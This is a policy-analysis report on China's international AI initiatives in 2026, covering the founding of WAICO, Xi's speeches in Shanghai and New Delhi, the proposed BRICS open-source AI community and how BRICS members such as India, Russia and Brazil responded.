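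Of the ten BRICS partner countries, Belarus, Cuba, Kazakhstan, Malaysia, Uzbekistan and Vietnam were among the 37 signatories. Bolivia, Nigeria, Uganda and Thailand did not sign, although Thailand's prime minister, Anutin Charnvirakul, praised the founding of WAICO on stage in Shanghai.

The first-day signatories included 12 Asian and 10 African countries, according to Reuters' *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish global AI cooperation body* (2026). None of the 37 signatories belongs to the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich democracies. SESEC called WAICO a counterpart for developing countries to the Global Partnership on AI, which works under the OECD's principles. Brazil, Senegal and Serbia belong to that partnership and also signed up to WAICO, so some governments evidently did not see the two as alternatives.

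SESEC also cited a Chinese estimate that the 37 countries account for nearly half the world's land and population. By current figures, their share of the population is closer to 40%, and more than two-fifths of those people live in China. WAICO has a broad membership, but few members besides China train their own large models.

Brazil had reasons to sign besides AI governance. It was also discussing digital infrastructure, cloud computing, semiconductors and critical minerals with China, according to *Brazil and China among founding members of international organisation for AI co-operation* (2026), a notice from Forum Macao, a Chinese-backed forum for Portuguese-speaking countries. With those talks under way, Brazil had little to gain by staying out of a body that asks for few commitments.

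### Xi's speech in Shanghai

Xi spoke at the World AI Conference on 17 July, before Guterres and the leaders of Kazakhstan, Cambodia and Thailand. In *Forum*, a set of comments published by Stanford University's DigiChina project, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies in Berlin called the speech one of his most significant public statements on AI. Xi had previously made most of his remarks on AI in closed sessions of the Politburo, the Communist Party's leadership body, and outsiders saw only summaries of them.

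*Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (Xi, 2026) endorses open source in the first of its four main points. Xi asked countries to "encourage open source, openness, collaboration and sharing" as part of a wider appeal to spread AI through industry. He did not define open source or promise that China would release any particular model, but the timing gave his endorsement some weight. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China, a research consultancy, noted speculation that Chinese companies would soon stop giving away their models because training costs were rising and more powerful models were riskier to release. There were also reports that Beijing might restrict foreign access. Schaefer took the speech as a sign that China was not yet ready to abandon open source.

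The Chinese company Moonshot AI released its Kimi K3 model to coincide with the conference. Moonshot said it would be the largest open-source model in the world, with 2.8 trillion parameters (Ng and Chan, 2026, *China's Xi calls for more global efforts to guide AI*, Associated Press). That is more than four times the size of DeepSeek-R1.

Xi made three specific pledges. China would give developing countries 5,000 places in AI training and seminars over five years. It would develop AI application cooperation centres with the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, the Arab League, the African Union, the Community of Latin American and Caribbean States, the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation and BRICS. It would also enable 30 countries to use MAZU, a Chinese system that uses AI to warn of dangerous weather.

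The training offer is modest. Its 5,000 places over five years come to 1,000 a year, or seven or eight a year for each country if China divided them equally among about 130 developing countries. That could still help a small ministry where only a few officials deal with AI. But it would not produce the engineers a country needs to adapt and maintain its own models unless the courses were long and technical, and Xi gave no details of their length or content.

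MAZU is the easiest of the three pledges to check, because it is clear whether a weather service uses the system. It also meets a need that has little to do with rivalry over AI, since many poor countries lack adequate flood and storm warnings. The pledge on centres is vaguer. China already had a centre for BRICS in Shanghai, and Xi did not say whether he meant to expand it or build another. He also gave no budget for any of the centres.

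The training places are the closest precedent for the New Delhi proposal, in which Xi again offered AI seminars and courses, this time to BRICS countries. He also made his general support for open source more concrete there by proposing a community that China would lead. Two months earlier, WAICO's plans had already included open-source ecosystems that members would build together. The proposed joint work on large language models had no direct counterpart in Shanghai. The BRICS application centre could in principle host such work, but Xi had described it as a place for using AI rather than developing models.

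Xi's second main point was about risk. He called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to prevent misuse and to "ensure that AI is always under human control". The 2023 initiative had made the same demand. Near the end he urged countries to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". According to Arcesati, this was Xi's first known reference to the risk of losing control of AI in particular, although in January he had raised a similar concern about future technologies in general.

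Specialists disagreed about how significant this was. Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group, a political risk consultancy, saw a real shift in emphasis, because Chinese leaders had previously left safety to the end of their remarks or mentioned it only in passing. Lu thought the danger looked less remote now that Chinese models had come close to the most advanced ones, and that China could hardly claim to lead on AI without addressing concerns other countries shared. Arcesati was more cautious, finding it unclear whether the leadership worried about AI systems pursuing the wrong goals, as safety researchers do. In Chinese policy, "control" can also mean political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. An essay published the day before in the party's main theoretical journal had used the term even more broadly, to mean preserving human judgement.

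Xi's passages on risk are hard to reconcile with his endorsement of open source, and he did not discuss the tension. An open-weight release is hard to reverse, so most of the monitoring and emergency response he described would come too late if the model turned out to be dangerous. Schaefer expected China to require more testing before release and to set stricter rules on what companies may publish. A foreign government relying on Chinese models could reasonably take the speech as encouragement for now, but not as a guarantee of future releases.

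Xi also criticised the United States without naming it. He said AI should not be "a solo performance by a single country" and asked others to oppose "overstretching the national security concept". The Next Web's *Xi tells World AI Conference no single country should monopolise AI* linked the second remark to American controls on chip exports. The complaint was familiar to BRICS members such as Russia and Iran, which are under American sanctions.

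### Public goods or a bid for influence

Guterres was the most prominent supporter of the view that China is providing something poorer countries need. In Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), he called WAICO a "natural development" of the 2023 initiative and said that every nation needed a seat at the table. He added that computing power, data and expertise remain concentrated in a few places, while developing countries receive very little AI investment. As head of the UN, he has a reason to welcome efforts that promise to strengthen its role, but few people would dispute his description of this gap between countries.

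Leaders of smaller states asked for help in similar terms. In China Daily's *Xi calls for equitable AI governance* (2026), Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, said that no country should remain merely a consumer of AI. Cambodia's prime minister, Hun Manet, wanted access to data infrastructure and locally adapted tools. Both were guests of the Chinese government, and a state newspaper chose the quotations, so they reveal little about Beijing's motives but are better evidence of demand for such help. Johanna Costigan, an editor at DigiChina, likewise thought that China's offers carried weight in most of the world, which has no leading AI laboratories.

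Chinese companies had also released AI models that developing countries could use before WAICO existed. Ng and Chan reported that open models such as DeepSeek appeal to users there and are often cheaper than American models, which are mostly closed. A university can download such a model without joining a Chinese organisation or attending a Chinese course. This supports the public-goods reading, though the companies also had commercial reasons for releasing the models.

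Schaefer saw a bid for influence and markets. She thought the popularity of open Chinese models gave Beijing a rare chance to make other countries dependent on the Chinese "stack", the chips, models and software that AI services run on. She described WAICO as a way to move the Global South onto that stack. Xi was betting that countries which could not afford the leading American models, and resented following rules written elsewhere, would find a Shanghai alternative attractive.

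WAICO's own tasks provide some evidence for this. They include a platform for matching supply with demand, and China has far more AI to sell than any other member. The first main product of China's BRICS centre was also guidance for companies expanding abroad. At the July conference, Huawei displayed the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, a large computing system that does not use Nvidia's best chips. A government that starts with a free Chinese model may later want hardware that runs it well, which Huawei would like to supply. The training and the weather system may still be useful to those who receive them.

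George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy in Washington, told the Associated Press that WAICO could be seen as China's answer to Pax Silica. The two are more alike as diplomatic projects than in what they do. Pax Silica's members mostly contribute chip industries, minerals or capital, while WAICO mainly offers training and technology to countries that have little of either. WAICO's most direct American competitor is the export package that Kratsios promoted in New Delhi in February. China and the United States both want poorer countries to adopt their companies' technology, and have begun offering training or technical staff to go with it.

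SESEC compared WAICO with the Belt and Road Initiative and left open whether it would lead to genuine pluralism or to members adopting Chinese standards in practice. Costigan doubted that China would put its promises of cultural diversity above its political preferences. Her example was Taiwan, which is developing a language model with local government data, minority languages and traditional Chinese characters, partly to rely less on mainland models. She found it hard to imagine Beijing supporting that project. But Taiwan is an extreme case because Beijing claims it as part of China. Chinese officials would have much less reason to object to a model in Amharic or Portuguese.

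The two readings are compatible for most of what China has offered so far. An Ethiopian official can learn something useful on a course in Shanghai and also come home more inclined to buy from Huawei. The readings would conflict if WAICO's members wanted something that harmed Chinese interests, such as a standard requiring developers to disclose their training data, which most Chinese companies keep private. If the Council could adopt such a standard over China's objections, the case that WAICO gives poorer countries a real voice would be much stronger.

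Schaefer was not sure the bid for influence would work. She considered WAICO's offer more attractive than most, but China's earlier attempts to set up technology governance organisations had not been particularly successful. She wanted to see a broader range of countries sign before she believed it was gaining ground. Eight more countries signed by the end of July, most of them in Asia and Africa, but the total rose by only one more by November.

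## What Xi proposed in New Delhi on 12 and 13 September 2026

Xi gave two speeches at the summit. On the afternoon of 12 September he urged BRICS members to cooperate on open-source AI, invited them to take part in WAICO and proposed an initiative on AI in industry. He announced the open-source community the next morning, as the first of five initiatives. According to Hindustan Times' *China will lead creation of open source AI for Brics* (2026), he gave the second speech in the summit's outreach session, and the Russian state outlet Vesti called the meeting BRICS+. Both terms normally mean that non-members are taking part, but Xi offered the community to "BRICS countries" and did not say whether the ten partner countries could join.

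### AI as a source of growth

In the first speech, Xi gave BRICS the role of pioneer in innovation, peace, exchange between civilisations and reform of global governance. He discussed AI under innovation. He said BRICS countries should "firmly seize the initiative" and "encourage open-source development, openness, cooperation and sharing", in the English wording of Xinhua's *Xi says BRICS world's most influential platform for emerging markets cooperation* (2026). He had used almost the same words about openness in Shanghai in July.

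In his passage on global governance, Xi said the Global South should have more say in cyberspace, outer space and the deep sea, but he did not mention AI. On 13 September he used one sentence to call for faster work on a "consensus-based global AI governance framework". Neither speech repeated his Shanghai demand that AI stay under human control. Governments that mostly want more AI may not have wanted to hear warnings, but the omission is awkward because his plan would spread models that nobody can withdraw once they are released.

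Seven of the 11 members had already signed the WAICO agreement, so Xi's invitation mattered most to the other four: India, Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. He asked for "active" participation but did not explicitly ask anyone to sign, so a hesitant government could respond by sending observers.

In the Chinese text, Xi also invited members to take part in an "international AI application cooperation centre" that China is building for BRICS countries and others. Xinhua's English version of the invitation mentions only WAICO. The centre is probably the BRICS one among those he had promised in Shanghai, though "and others" suggests it will also serve other countries.

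Later in the speech Xi spoke against countries that leave international bodies, break agreements or "set up a separate stove", a Chinese idiom for starting a rival operation. He was presumably criticising the United States. A government that wants the UN to lead on AI could make the same complaint about WAICO, although China says the organisation supports the UN.

Xi's new proposal that day was the "Brics Initiative on Artificial Intelligence Empowering New Industrialisation", as Hindustan Times translated it. "New industrialisation" is a Chinese policy term for upgrading industry with digital and cleaner technology. Xi described the initiative in half a sentence, saying that China would work with all parties on research, development and applications, and deepen cooperation on supply chains. He then said that "decoupling" would not stop BRICS countries from developing and that a "small yard,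 high fence" would only confine those who built it. American officials had used "small yard, high fence" to describe strict controls on a narrow range of technology, including advanced chips.

A month later Bian Yongzu (2026), a visiting scholar at Yale University, suggested some uses in *AI Will Become a New Growth Engine for BRICS Economic Cooperation*, an essay in the Chinese state magazine China Today. Brazil, China and India could share software that identifies crops, predicts pests and controls irrigation. Oil producers such as Saudi Arabia and Russia could use AI to cut maintenance costs, and power companies could use it to forecast demand. Bian also wanted the New Development Bank and the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank to lend for data centres and computing networks, and suggested a fund for BRICS technology companies. Xi had proposed none of this funding. On 13 September he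 expressed general support for the New Development Bank, without connecting it to AI.

In Bian's example of the electric car industry, countries with minerals would mine and process them, countries with factories would make batteries and cars, countries with "technological advantages" would develop the software and AI, and countries with large populations would provide the market. Every country in such a chain could earn more than it does now, but most of the AI development would stay in China, which is a possible drawback for the other members.

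### "Community", "zone" or "section"

Xi said in the second speech, according to Xinhua's official English version, that "China will be a pioneer in establishing a BRICS AI open source community". In Chinese, he called it a 开源专区 (*kaiyuan zhuanqu*). *Kaiyuan* means "open source", and a *zhuanqu* is an area set aside for one purpose, such as a supermarket's imported food section or the part of a website devoted to a particular brand.

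The ordinary Chinese word for an online community is 社区 (*shequ*), which ModelScope uses in its Chinese name and Xi's speechwriters would have known. They used a different term, 特殊经济区, for the special economic zones in the second initiative, so the wording doesn't imply that the AI zone would have its own taxes or laws.

Journalists translated the term in several ways. Euronews' *China's Xi Jinping proposes BRICS 'open-source AI zone'* (2026) used "zone", while Vesti used both "zone" and a word for a site or platform. RT en Español's *China creará una plataforma de inteligencia artificial de código abierto para los* (2026) used "platform". Hindustan Times wrote in its headline that China would lead the creation of "open source AI for Brics", which could be read as a promise of new models. Xi promised a place for open-source AI but did not say that China would build a model for it.

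The official English term implies a more ambitious project than the other translations do, because a community needs members who contribute, while China could open a section of a website by itself. The Chinese wording could describe at least three projects of very different sizes.

The smallest version would be a BRICS section on an existing Chinese site. Engineers could set one up within weeks by collecting suitable models, translating the instructions and adding datasets in Portuguese, Hindi or Amharic. ModelScope would be an obvious candidate. In a ModelScope report, *The Global Value and Practice of the AI Open-Source Ecosystem*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) counted more than 170,000 models, nearly 30,000 datasets and over 25 million users. The site had also given away more than 100 million hours of computing on graphics processors, roughly what 3,300 processors would supply if they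 had run continuously since the site opened in late 2022.

China's industry ministry has another possible base for the BRICS community. In August Tao Qing, a ministry official, said a "national-level" open-source AI community had more than 11 million users and 70,000 models (China Electronics News, 2026). These figures are so far below ModelScope's that they presumably describe a different platform. Tao also said the ministry would make China's open-source infrastructure better able to support use abroad. A BRICS section would suit that aim, but neither Tao nor Xi connected the two.

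A separate BRICS platform would take more work. It would need its own accounts, rules and staff, and probably servers in several countries to make downloads fast and reliable. It could give other members more say than a section on a company's site would, but it would start with few users, and its operators would have to persuade developers to post their work on one more site.

The third possibility is a physical site. ModelScope has one in Hangzhou, with shared offices for people starting companies and training sessions run by a local technology firm, according to *From open-source debate to on-the-ground practice* (2026), a city government page. China could open a similar site for visiting BRICS developers and combine it with a website. This would fit the training that Xi offered in the same sentence, but it would help the few people who could travel there much more than a programmer working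 from Addis Ababa.

### Models, courses and an "open ecosystem"

The second part of the offer is support for "cooperation in developing and applying large language models". Developing a model together would be harder than applying one. A Chinese laboratory might train a model for several BRICS languages, for example, while universities in Ethiopia, Brazil and Indonesia collect texts and check the answers. The partners would have to agree on who pays for the chips, whose data to use and who can use the weights. Applying a model costs much less. A Brazilian software company could adapt an existing Chinese model with some technical help from its developer, then sell it to law firms.

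Xi promised to "support" both kinds of work, which could mean anything from paying for a training run to hosting a conference. He did not say that the resulting models had to be open. The initiative's heading includes "open source", but the wording of this part would still allow a Chinese company to cooperate with an Indonesian bank on a private model.

The third part, training, is the easiest for China to deliver. The English text lists "specialized AI seminars and training courses" as two things, while the Chinese uses a single phrase based on 研修 (*yanxiu*), the usual term for the short courses that the Chinese government runs for foreign officials. Xi probably meant similar courses. They could teach ministry officials how to buy AI or write rules for it, but they would be too short to train engineers.

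Xi did not say how many places there would be, and it is unclear whether they would be in addition to the 5,000 he had offered developing countries in Shanghai or part of them. In the same speech, he said China had trained more than 200,000 professionals under its Global Development Initiative, which began in 2021. That is about 40,000 a year, or 40 times the rate of the Shanghai offer on AI, so China could evidently train many more people in AI if it chose to.

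The last part, an "open ecosystem for AI", is the vaguest. An AI ecosystem is the set of models, software, chips, companies and users that depend on one another. Xi switched here from 开源, "open source", to 开放, "open", which Chinese leaders also use for opening the economy to trade and investment. An ecosystem could be open in that sense and still include closed models, paid cloud services and Huawei's chips, as long as foreigners could buy or connect to them.

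Some people in Chinese industry are also using the term "open source" more broadly. Wang Jian, the founder of Alibaba's cloud business, said its meaning was shifting from open code to open "resources", so that individuals need not repeat huge investments. In that sense, an open-source community could share computing time and data as well as weights. This would help other BRICS members more than sharing weights they can already download, but it would cost the host far more, and members would depend on the host to keep its machines available.

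### Whether China can start alone

Xi's choice of verbs suggests that China does not plan to wait for the other BRICS members. He said that China "will" act on the community, and he made similar promises about two other projects that a single government can organise. He used "proposes" for projects that depend on several governments.

| Project | Official English | Chinese verb |
|---|---|---|
| Open-source AI community | "will be a pioneer in establishing" | 将率先建设 |
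| Special economic zone partnership | "proposes to establish" | 提议建设 |
| Forum on trade in services | "will hold" | 将举办 |
| Cloud platform | "will push for establishing" | 将推动建立 |
| Smart factories | "stands ready to assist" | 愿协助 |
| Engineers' alliance | "proposes to set up" | 提议建立 |
| Youth exchange on science and technology | "will launch" | 将实施 |

The pattern makes practical sense because China can host a forum or invite young scientists without a BRICS decision, but it can't coordinate other countries' economic zones or make them recognise its engineers' qualifications. The cloud platform falls in between, presumably because China could build it alone but would want foreign companies and agencies on it from the start.

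The adverb 率先 (*shuaixian*) supports the same reading. It means being the first to do something, often as an example to others. Euronews wrote that China "will lead" the creation of the zone, and Vesti used a Russian verb for heading a joint effort, which both suggest a group project with China in charge. The official English translation, "pioneer", is closer to the Chinese.

China turned an earlier BRICS summit announcement into an institution at home in about six months, as it had done before with the AI centre in Shanghai. In Rio in July 2025 the Chinese premier, Li Qiang, announced a research centre for China and BRICS on "new quality productive forces", Xi's term for advanced, technology-based industry. The centre had opened in Beijing by early January 2026, according to Science and Technology Daily's *China-BRICS New Quality Productive Forces Research Center Opens* (2026). A vice-minister,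 Chen Jiachang, spoke at the opening ceremony. The centre is to combine a physical site with a digital one and serve as an international platform for BRICS research cooperation.

Both of those centres have "China-BRICS" in their names, which makes it clear that China is offering something to the other members. Xi called the new project simply a BRICS community. The difference may be only stylistic, but a member that objected to a Chinese company or ministry running something in the group's name would have reason to ask for a different title or a share in running it.

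China can therefore build the platform, put Chinese models on it and invite users without anyone's consent. Foreign developers could sign up without asking their governments. China would need other states' agreement only for a joint declaration, shared funding or data they control. A government that disliked the project could block access to it, as India has done with TikTok and many other Chinese apps since 2020.

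### The other four initiatives

Xi's second initiative, on trade and investment, has the least to do with AI. Under the special economic zone partnership, members would set up an "intelligent portal" and coordinate policies. The portal might use AI to guide investors through each zone's rules, though "intelligent" is a very common label for Chinese government websites. The forum on trade in services, which China will hold in 2027, could matter more for AI, since selling access to an AI model across a border is trade in services.

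The third initiative, a cloud platform, could supply the computing power that an open-source community would most need. Cloud platforms normally rent computing over the internet, so a university without its own data centre can fine-tune a model or run one for its students. If this platform included suitable processors, a user could find a model in the BRICS community and run it on the BRICS cloud, but would then depend on whoever operated the servers, much as users of a closed model do.

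The cloud platform may supply no computing and be mainly a directory and meeting place for businesses, like the matchmaking platform at China's BRICS centre in Shanghai. The English text has "digital ecosystem cloud platform", but the Chinese literally means "digital industry cloud platform". Xi also grouped it with digital skills training, technological exchange and "industrial alignment", which in Chinese usually means matching companies with partners and customers.

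The fourth initiative would take AI into factories. A smart factory uses sensors and software to run machines, spot faulty products and predict when a part will fail. Cameras with image-recognition software can check every item on a production line, while a human inspector might check only a few. Much of this work needs small, specialised models. Large language models are useful mainly for supporting tasks, such as searching manuals or helping engineers write code for the machines. A community restricted to language models would therefore cover only a small part of what a smart factory uses.

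In *Advancing Smart Manufacturing, Upgrading Greater BRICS Cooperation*, an opinion piece for the Chinese site Huanqiu, Wang Yuanying (2026) argued that such factories could help poorer countries earn more from their resources. Indonesia, for example, is trying to do everything from mining nickel to making and recycling batteries. Wang wanted BRICS countries to coordinate policies on industrial software, data, equipment and skills. China has plenty of all four to sell. Xi also offered to help develop "standards and norms", which could favour Chinese suppliers, as WAICO's might.

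The last initiative, on talent, addresses the shortage that short seminars can't fix. In the engineers' alliance, members would train engineers together and recognise one another's standards of competence. An Egyptian engineer could study partly in China, learn to run and adapt large models, and have the qualification accepted in Brazil. Mutual recognition is slow because professional bodies in many countries set their own requirements and are reluctant to give up control of them. Xi did not limit the alliance to AI, so it could concentrate on civil or electrical engineering instead. The youth exchange would be quicker to organise, but he did not say how many people it would include or how long they would stay.

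### What Xi did not specify

Xi left out most of what another government would need to know before joining the open-source community:

- the host, meaning the ministry, company or foundation that would run the community, and the country where its servers would be
- the budget, and whether other members would have to contribute
- a timetable, since the only date in the five initiatives is for the 2027 trade forum
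- the licences, which would determine whether a company in Jakarta could sell a product built on the models
- the choice of models, including whether China's newest and strongest would be among them and whether other members could add their own
- compute, either as chips or as free time on Chinese servers
- governance, including who would admit members, remove uploads and settle disputes
- safety rules, such as tests before release and a procedure for dealing with a dangerous model

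He also did not explain how the community would relate to WAICO's own open-source plans. WAICO could host the community, but India and the other BRICS members that had not signed might object. If the two stay separate, China will ask many of the same governments to support two similar projects.

Xi gave no figures for any of the five initiatives in New Delhi, though he had given them for digital education in Kazan and for AI training in Shanghai. The lack of figures is better evidence of how serious China is than the lack of licence details, since leaders rarely discuss software licences in a summit speech. The planning may still have been at an early stage, or Beijing may have been saving the details for its own year as BRICS chair. Xinhua's *Let Emerging Technologies Light the Way to Shared Prosperity* (2026), a commentary published within days of the speech, repeated the promises and praised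 China's willingness to turn advanced technology into public goods, but gave no host, budget or date.

The choice of models will probably matter most to users. A website that only collected existing Chinese models would save some searching but give users little they didn't have. Xi did not commit to keep publishing future models under licences that Beijing could not change afterwards, though such a commitment would be much more useful to a hospital or ministry planning several years ahead.

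## How BRICS members responded, September to December 2026

The BRICS leaders adopted their joint declaration on 12 September, a day before Xi announced the open-source community, so it could not have been a response to his speech. It is still relevant because every member accepted its statements on AI. Indian newspapers and Chinese analysts responded to the proposal within a day or two.

### The leaders' wording on AI

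The declaration has 140 paragraphs, on subjects as varied as votes at the International Monetary Fund and the historical trade in enslaved Africans (Sputnik Türkiye, *140 maddelik BRICS sonuç bildirgesinin tam metni*, 2026). On AI, the leaders recognised "immense opportunities" for economic growth and sustainable development (Zhang, *BRICS leaders adopt joint declaration at summit in New Delhi*, 2026). They also wanted governments to work together to widen access to AI "while ensuring its safety, security, inclusiveness and reliability" (quoted by Stan).

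Both phrases closely follow the foreign ministers' May statement, which drew on India's AI Impact declaration. Diplomats often reuse agreed wording because reopening it gives every member another chance to object. Iran and the United Arab Emirates were still arguing about the war in the last hours before the deal, and nobody had much reason to reopen a passage on AI that had caused no trouble in May. The negotiators had probably settled most of that passage months before Xi spoke.

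The leaders also treated AI as part of a wider digital programme, according to IANS's *India shows way forward on multipolar digital economy at BRICS Summit* (2026), a summary of an article by Tuhu Nugraha in the online magazine Modern Diplomacy. They supported "sovereign digital ecosystems" and digital public infrastructure, the shared systems for identity, payments and records that governments and companies can build services on. They also welcomed work on pilot projects and on a BRICS repository for such infrastructure. The declaration thus included a digital project that India, the summit's host, has promoted abroad for years.

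Stan, Zhang and IANS reported no wording that endorses open-source AI, even in the general terms the leaders had used in Rio.

### How much the omission shows

The declaration did not mention Xi's plan, and Stan took this as a sign that Xi had failed to win over the other leaders. BRICS Information Sharing & Exchanging Platform's *Xi pitches AI vision at BRICS summit as China competes with U.S.*, a summary of a Japan Times report, says only that the declaration did not explicitly endorse the plan. The more cautious wording is justified because the leaders had finished their text before Xi announced the plan.

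But the dates don't explain everything, because Chinese negotiators presumably knew what Xi was going to announce and could have asked for a sentence welcoming it. Either they asked and at least one member refused, or they did not ask, perhaps because they expected India to object or preferred to keep control of a project that China could start alone. It is impossible to tell which without the negotiators' drafts.

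China generally had no difficulty getting its policies into the declaration. In the Chinese text, the leaders praise China for removing tariffs on goods from the 53 African countries with which it has diplomatic relations. In the English version published by El Ciudadano, they speak of reforming global governance "in the spirit of extensive consultation, joint contribution and shared benefits", a Chinese formula that BRICS had used before. The tariff policy was easier to praise than the AI community because it was already in force and required nothing from the other members.

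BRICS has left Chinese AI projects out of its declarations before. The 2023 Johannesburg declaration did not mention the AI study group, but ministers took it up the following year. The omission of the open-source community from the September 2026 declaration is therefore weak evidence that anyone rejected the proposal.

Stan seems to say that the leaders left out both the open-source community and Xi's invitation to join WAICO. Timing can't explain the second omission, because WAICO's founders, including seven BRICS members, had signed their agreement two months earlier. The simplest explanation is that India or another member outside WAICO did not want BRICS to promote it. If so, the same governments would probably object to a joint text that placed the open-source community under WAICO.

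### India's path between Washington and Beijing

India had the most influence over the summit's wording, and it has its own plans for AI. The day after Xi's second speech, Hindustan Times' *Xi's open-source AI pitch* (2026) presented the proposal as a reminder of why New Delhi prefers a "third way". The newspaper traced this approach to the AI Impact Summit in February, where India proposed a path between Washington and Beijing.

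In practice, India's third way has meant working with both sides while paying for domestic alternatives. India joined the American-led Pax Silica and obtained voluntary commitments from the leading American AI companies. It also chaired BRICS, of which China is a member, and it subsidises chips for Indian developers who train their own models. A Chinese-led community could fit into this approach as one more source of models, but it would fit badly if India had to rely on it or if taking part made Washington less willing to license chip exports to India.

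Nugraha's article describes a similar approach in digital infrastructure. The Indian government says it has signed agreements with 24 countries to cooperate on such infrastructure, more to share architecture and design principles than to export finished products. Each country runs its own system, and common interfaces let the systems exchange information. An Indian payment service can then connect to a Brazilian one without either government handing over its records or control of its network.

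Nugraha did not apply this argument to Xi's proposal, but by the same reasoning India might accept common test questions for Hindi and Portuguese models, or a shared format for datasets. These would leave each country in charge of its own systems, unlike a single BRICS platform on Chinese servers. Open-weight models already give India much of the independence it wants, and it can use them without joining a community.

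In January 2025, India's finance ministry told its staff not to use tools such as ChatGPT and DeepSeek on office devices because of the risk to confidential documents. In the same week, the electronics minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said that India would host DeepSeek's models on Indian servers. The two decisions are consistent if the government's main worry is where the data goes. They also suggest that India could use a BRICS community's models while keeping its officials off the community's own servers.

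India's private commentators were divided. *China, India share objective interests in AI co-op* (Deng, 2026), an article in the Chinese state-run Global Times, reports that the Indian Express saw the proposal as giving developing countries another option besides the closed systems of large American companies. The Indian Express thought the proposal was particularly relevant to India, which has also asked for wider access to compute, datasets and models. It added that any shared models or cloud services would exist alongside the IndiaAI Mission, through which the government already funds the same things.

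The Times of India was more cautious and raised concerns about security and technological dependence. Before the summit, Sagar Vishnoi, a co-founder of the Indian organisation Future Shift Labs, had warned in the Hindustan Times that replacing Western cloud and technology providers with suppliers elsewhere would not by itself make a country technologically sovereign. His warning applies more strongly to Xi's proposed cloud platform than to downloadable models.

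Deng reports these Indian views second-hand, and a state newspaper had a reason to choose encouraging ones. It still reported the criticism, which makes it more likely that the criticism was prominent in India.

### What Chinese analysts expect from India

The analysts Deng interviewed agreed that the two countries have a lot to gain from each other. Xiang Ligang, who heads a technology industry alliance in Beijing, said India has a large market and is strong in software but weaker in infrastructure and manufacturing. Indian companies could adapt open models to local needs instead of starting from scratch. Xiang considered open-source models one of the most practical places to start, followed by training and uses in healthcare and manufacturing.

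That argument is sound on the technology, and Indian companies had acted on it before Xi spoke. Sarvam AI, for example, built one of its early models on French open weights. But it doesn't follow that India needs a Chinese-led community. An Indian hospital that wants to adapt a Chinese model needs the weights, some engineers and a machine to run it on. A community would help mainly if it offered something hard to find elsewhere, such as direct advice from the model's developers or well-prepared medical data.

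Hu Zhiyong, who directs the Center for Indian Studies at Zhejiang International Studies University, warned against overestimating what China and India could do soon. Hu named two obstacles, the gap in technological capability and the remaining political distrust, and noted that India has often examined Chinese technology and investment on national security and data security grounds. A Chinese state newspaper published Hu's comments a day after Xi's announcement and put the need for greater trust in its headline.

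The distrust has concrete causes. At least 20 Indian and four Chinese soldiers died in a fight on the disputed border in June 2020, after which India banned TikTok and many other Chinese apps. In 2025 Indian carmakers ran short of magnets after China began requiring licences to export certain rare earths. Deng's article attributes the problem mainly to Indian concerns. An Indian official could reply that China has already shown how it can use its position as a supplier.

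Relations had improved by the time of the summit. Xi and Modi met in New Delhi on 12 September and reaffirmed that their countries should be partners, not rivals. Deng presents AI as a test of whether such statements lead to practical work. It would be a hard first test, because AI involves personal data, industrial competition and military uses. Cooperation on a narrow task, such as a shared dataset for diagnosing tuberculosis, would be easier for both governments to defend at home than a common platform.

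### Russia and Brazil

Russia and Brazil had signed the WAICO agreement, so they had fewer political reasons than India to avoid a Chinese project. But each has its own AI programme.

Russia wants Chinese help without becoming dependent on it. At the start of 2025, President Vladimir Putin instructed the government and Sberbank, the country's largest state-controlled bank, to cooperate more closely with China on AI. That November, he said Russia must not become critically dependent on foreign AI systems and called for Russian models. Sberbank released the weights of one, GigaChat Ultra, the same month. It has about 700 billion parameters, slightly more than DeepSeek-R1. Russia could therefore contribute a model to a BRICS community as well as download models from other members.

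Russia also has a rival plan for BRICS. In December 2024 Putin announced an international AI alliance of national associations and development institutions from BRICS and other countries. It resembles the Russian proposal that communications ministers had noted in Innopolis. The two projects could divide the work, with the alliance connecting companies and the community hosting models, or they could compete for the attention of the same few developers.

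Russia and Iran got support in the New Delhi declaration on a subject closely related to Xi's proposal. According to the Chinese text, the leaders condemned economic sanctions that lack UN approval and wrote that such measures deepen the digital divide. Xi made a similar complaint in New Delhi about "small yard, high fence". Sanctions have cut Russian developers off from many Western services and chips, so a host outside American jurisdiction has a practical value for them that it doesn't have for most Brazilians.

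Brazil's main AI plan dates from July 2024 and sets aside about 23 billion reais (roughly $4 billion) through 2028. It includes a much more powerful national supercomputer, language models in Portuguese and AI for public services. Chinese open models could save Brazil some of the cost of training from scratch, and joint development could bring in Brazilian researchers who have suitable training texts. But the government has presented the plan as a way to gain technological independence, so a project in which China chose the models and ran the servers would meet only part of that aim.

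Brazil also has a diplomatic interest in how any future BRICS text describes the community. As chair in 2025, it led the drafting of the Rio statement, which put the UN at the centre of AI governance and encouraged open-source development. Brazil could support the community as a way to act on the statement's call for open-source development, provided that China did not present it as a substitute for the UN's role.

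### The other members

The remaining seven members' earlier agreements and purchases are a better guide to what they might want from the community than the shared wording of a declaration.

Developers in the United Arab Emirates already build on Chinese open models and run them on American hardware. In September 2025, a university in Abu Dhabi and the AI company G42 released K2 Think, a model for mathematical and scientific reasoning built from Alibaba's Qwen. It ran on chips from the American company Cerebras. The Emirates joined Pax Silica in January 2026, a month before India. Emirati developers can evidently use Chinese models well without a BRICS platform, and the government has much to lose if taking part puts its supply of American chips at risk.

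Saudi Arabia is in a similar position. Aramco, the state oil company, began running DeepSeek in its own data centre in 2025, and the kingdom is buying large numbers of American chips for its national AI company, Humain. Its place in BRICS remains unclear. Before the summit, the South African Presidency (2026) listed it among the full members. Six weeks later, IANS did not name it among the countries whose parliaments met in New Delhi. Saudi Arabia has little reason to commit to a BRICS AI project while it has not settled whether it belongs to BRICS.

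Indonesia signed the WAICO agreement, and its developers have also used American open models. In November 2024 two Indonesian companies, Indosat and GoTo, launched Sahabat-AI, a family of open models for Indonesian and several regional languages. They built the first versions on models from Google and Meta. Indonesian developers chose American models when those suited them, and would presumably judge a Chinese-led community by whether its models handled languages such as Javanese better.

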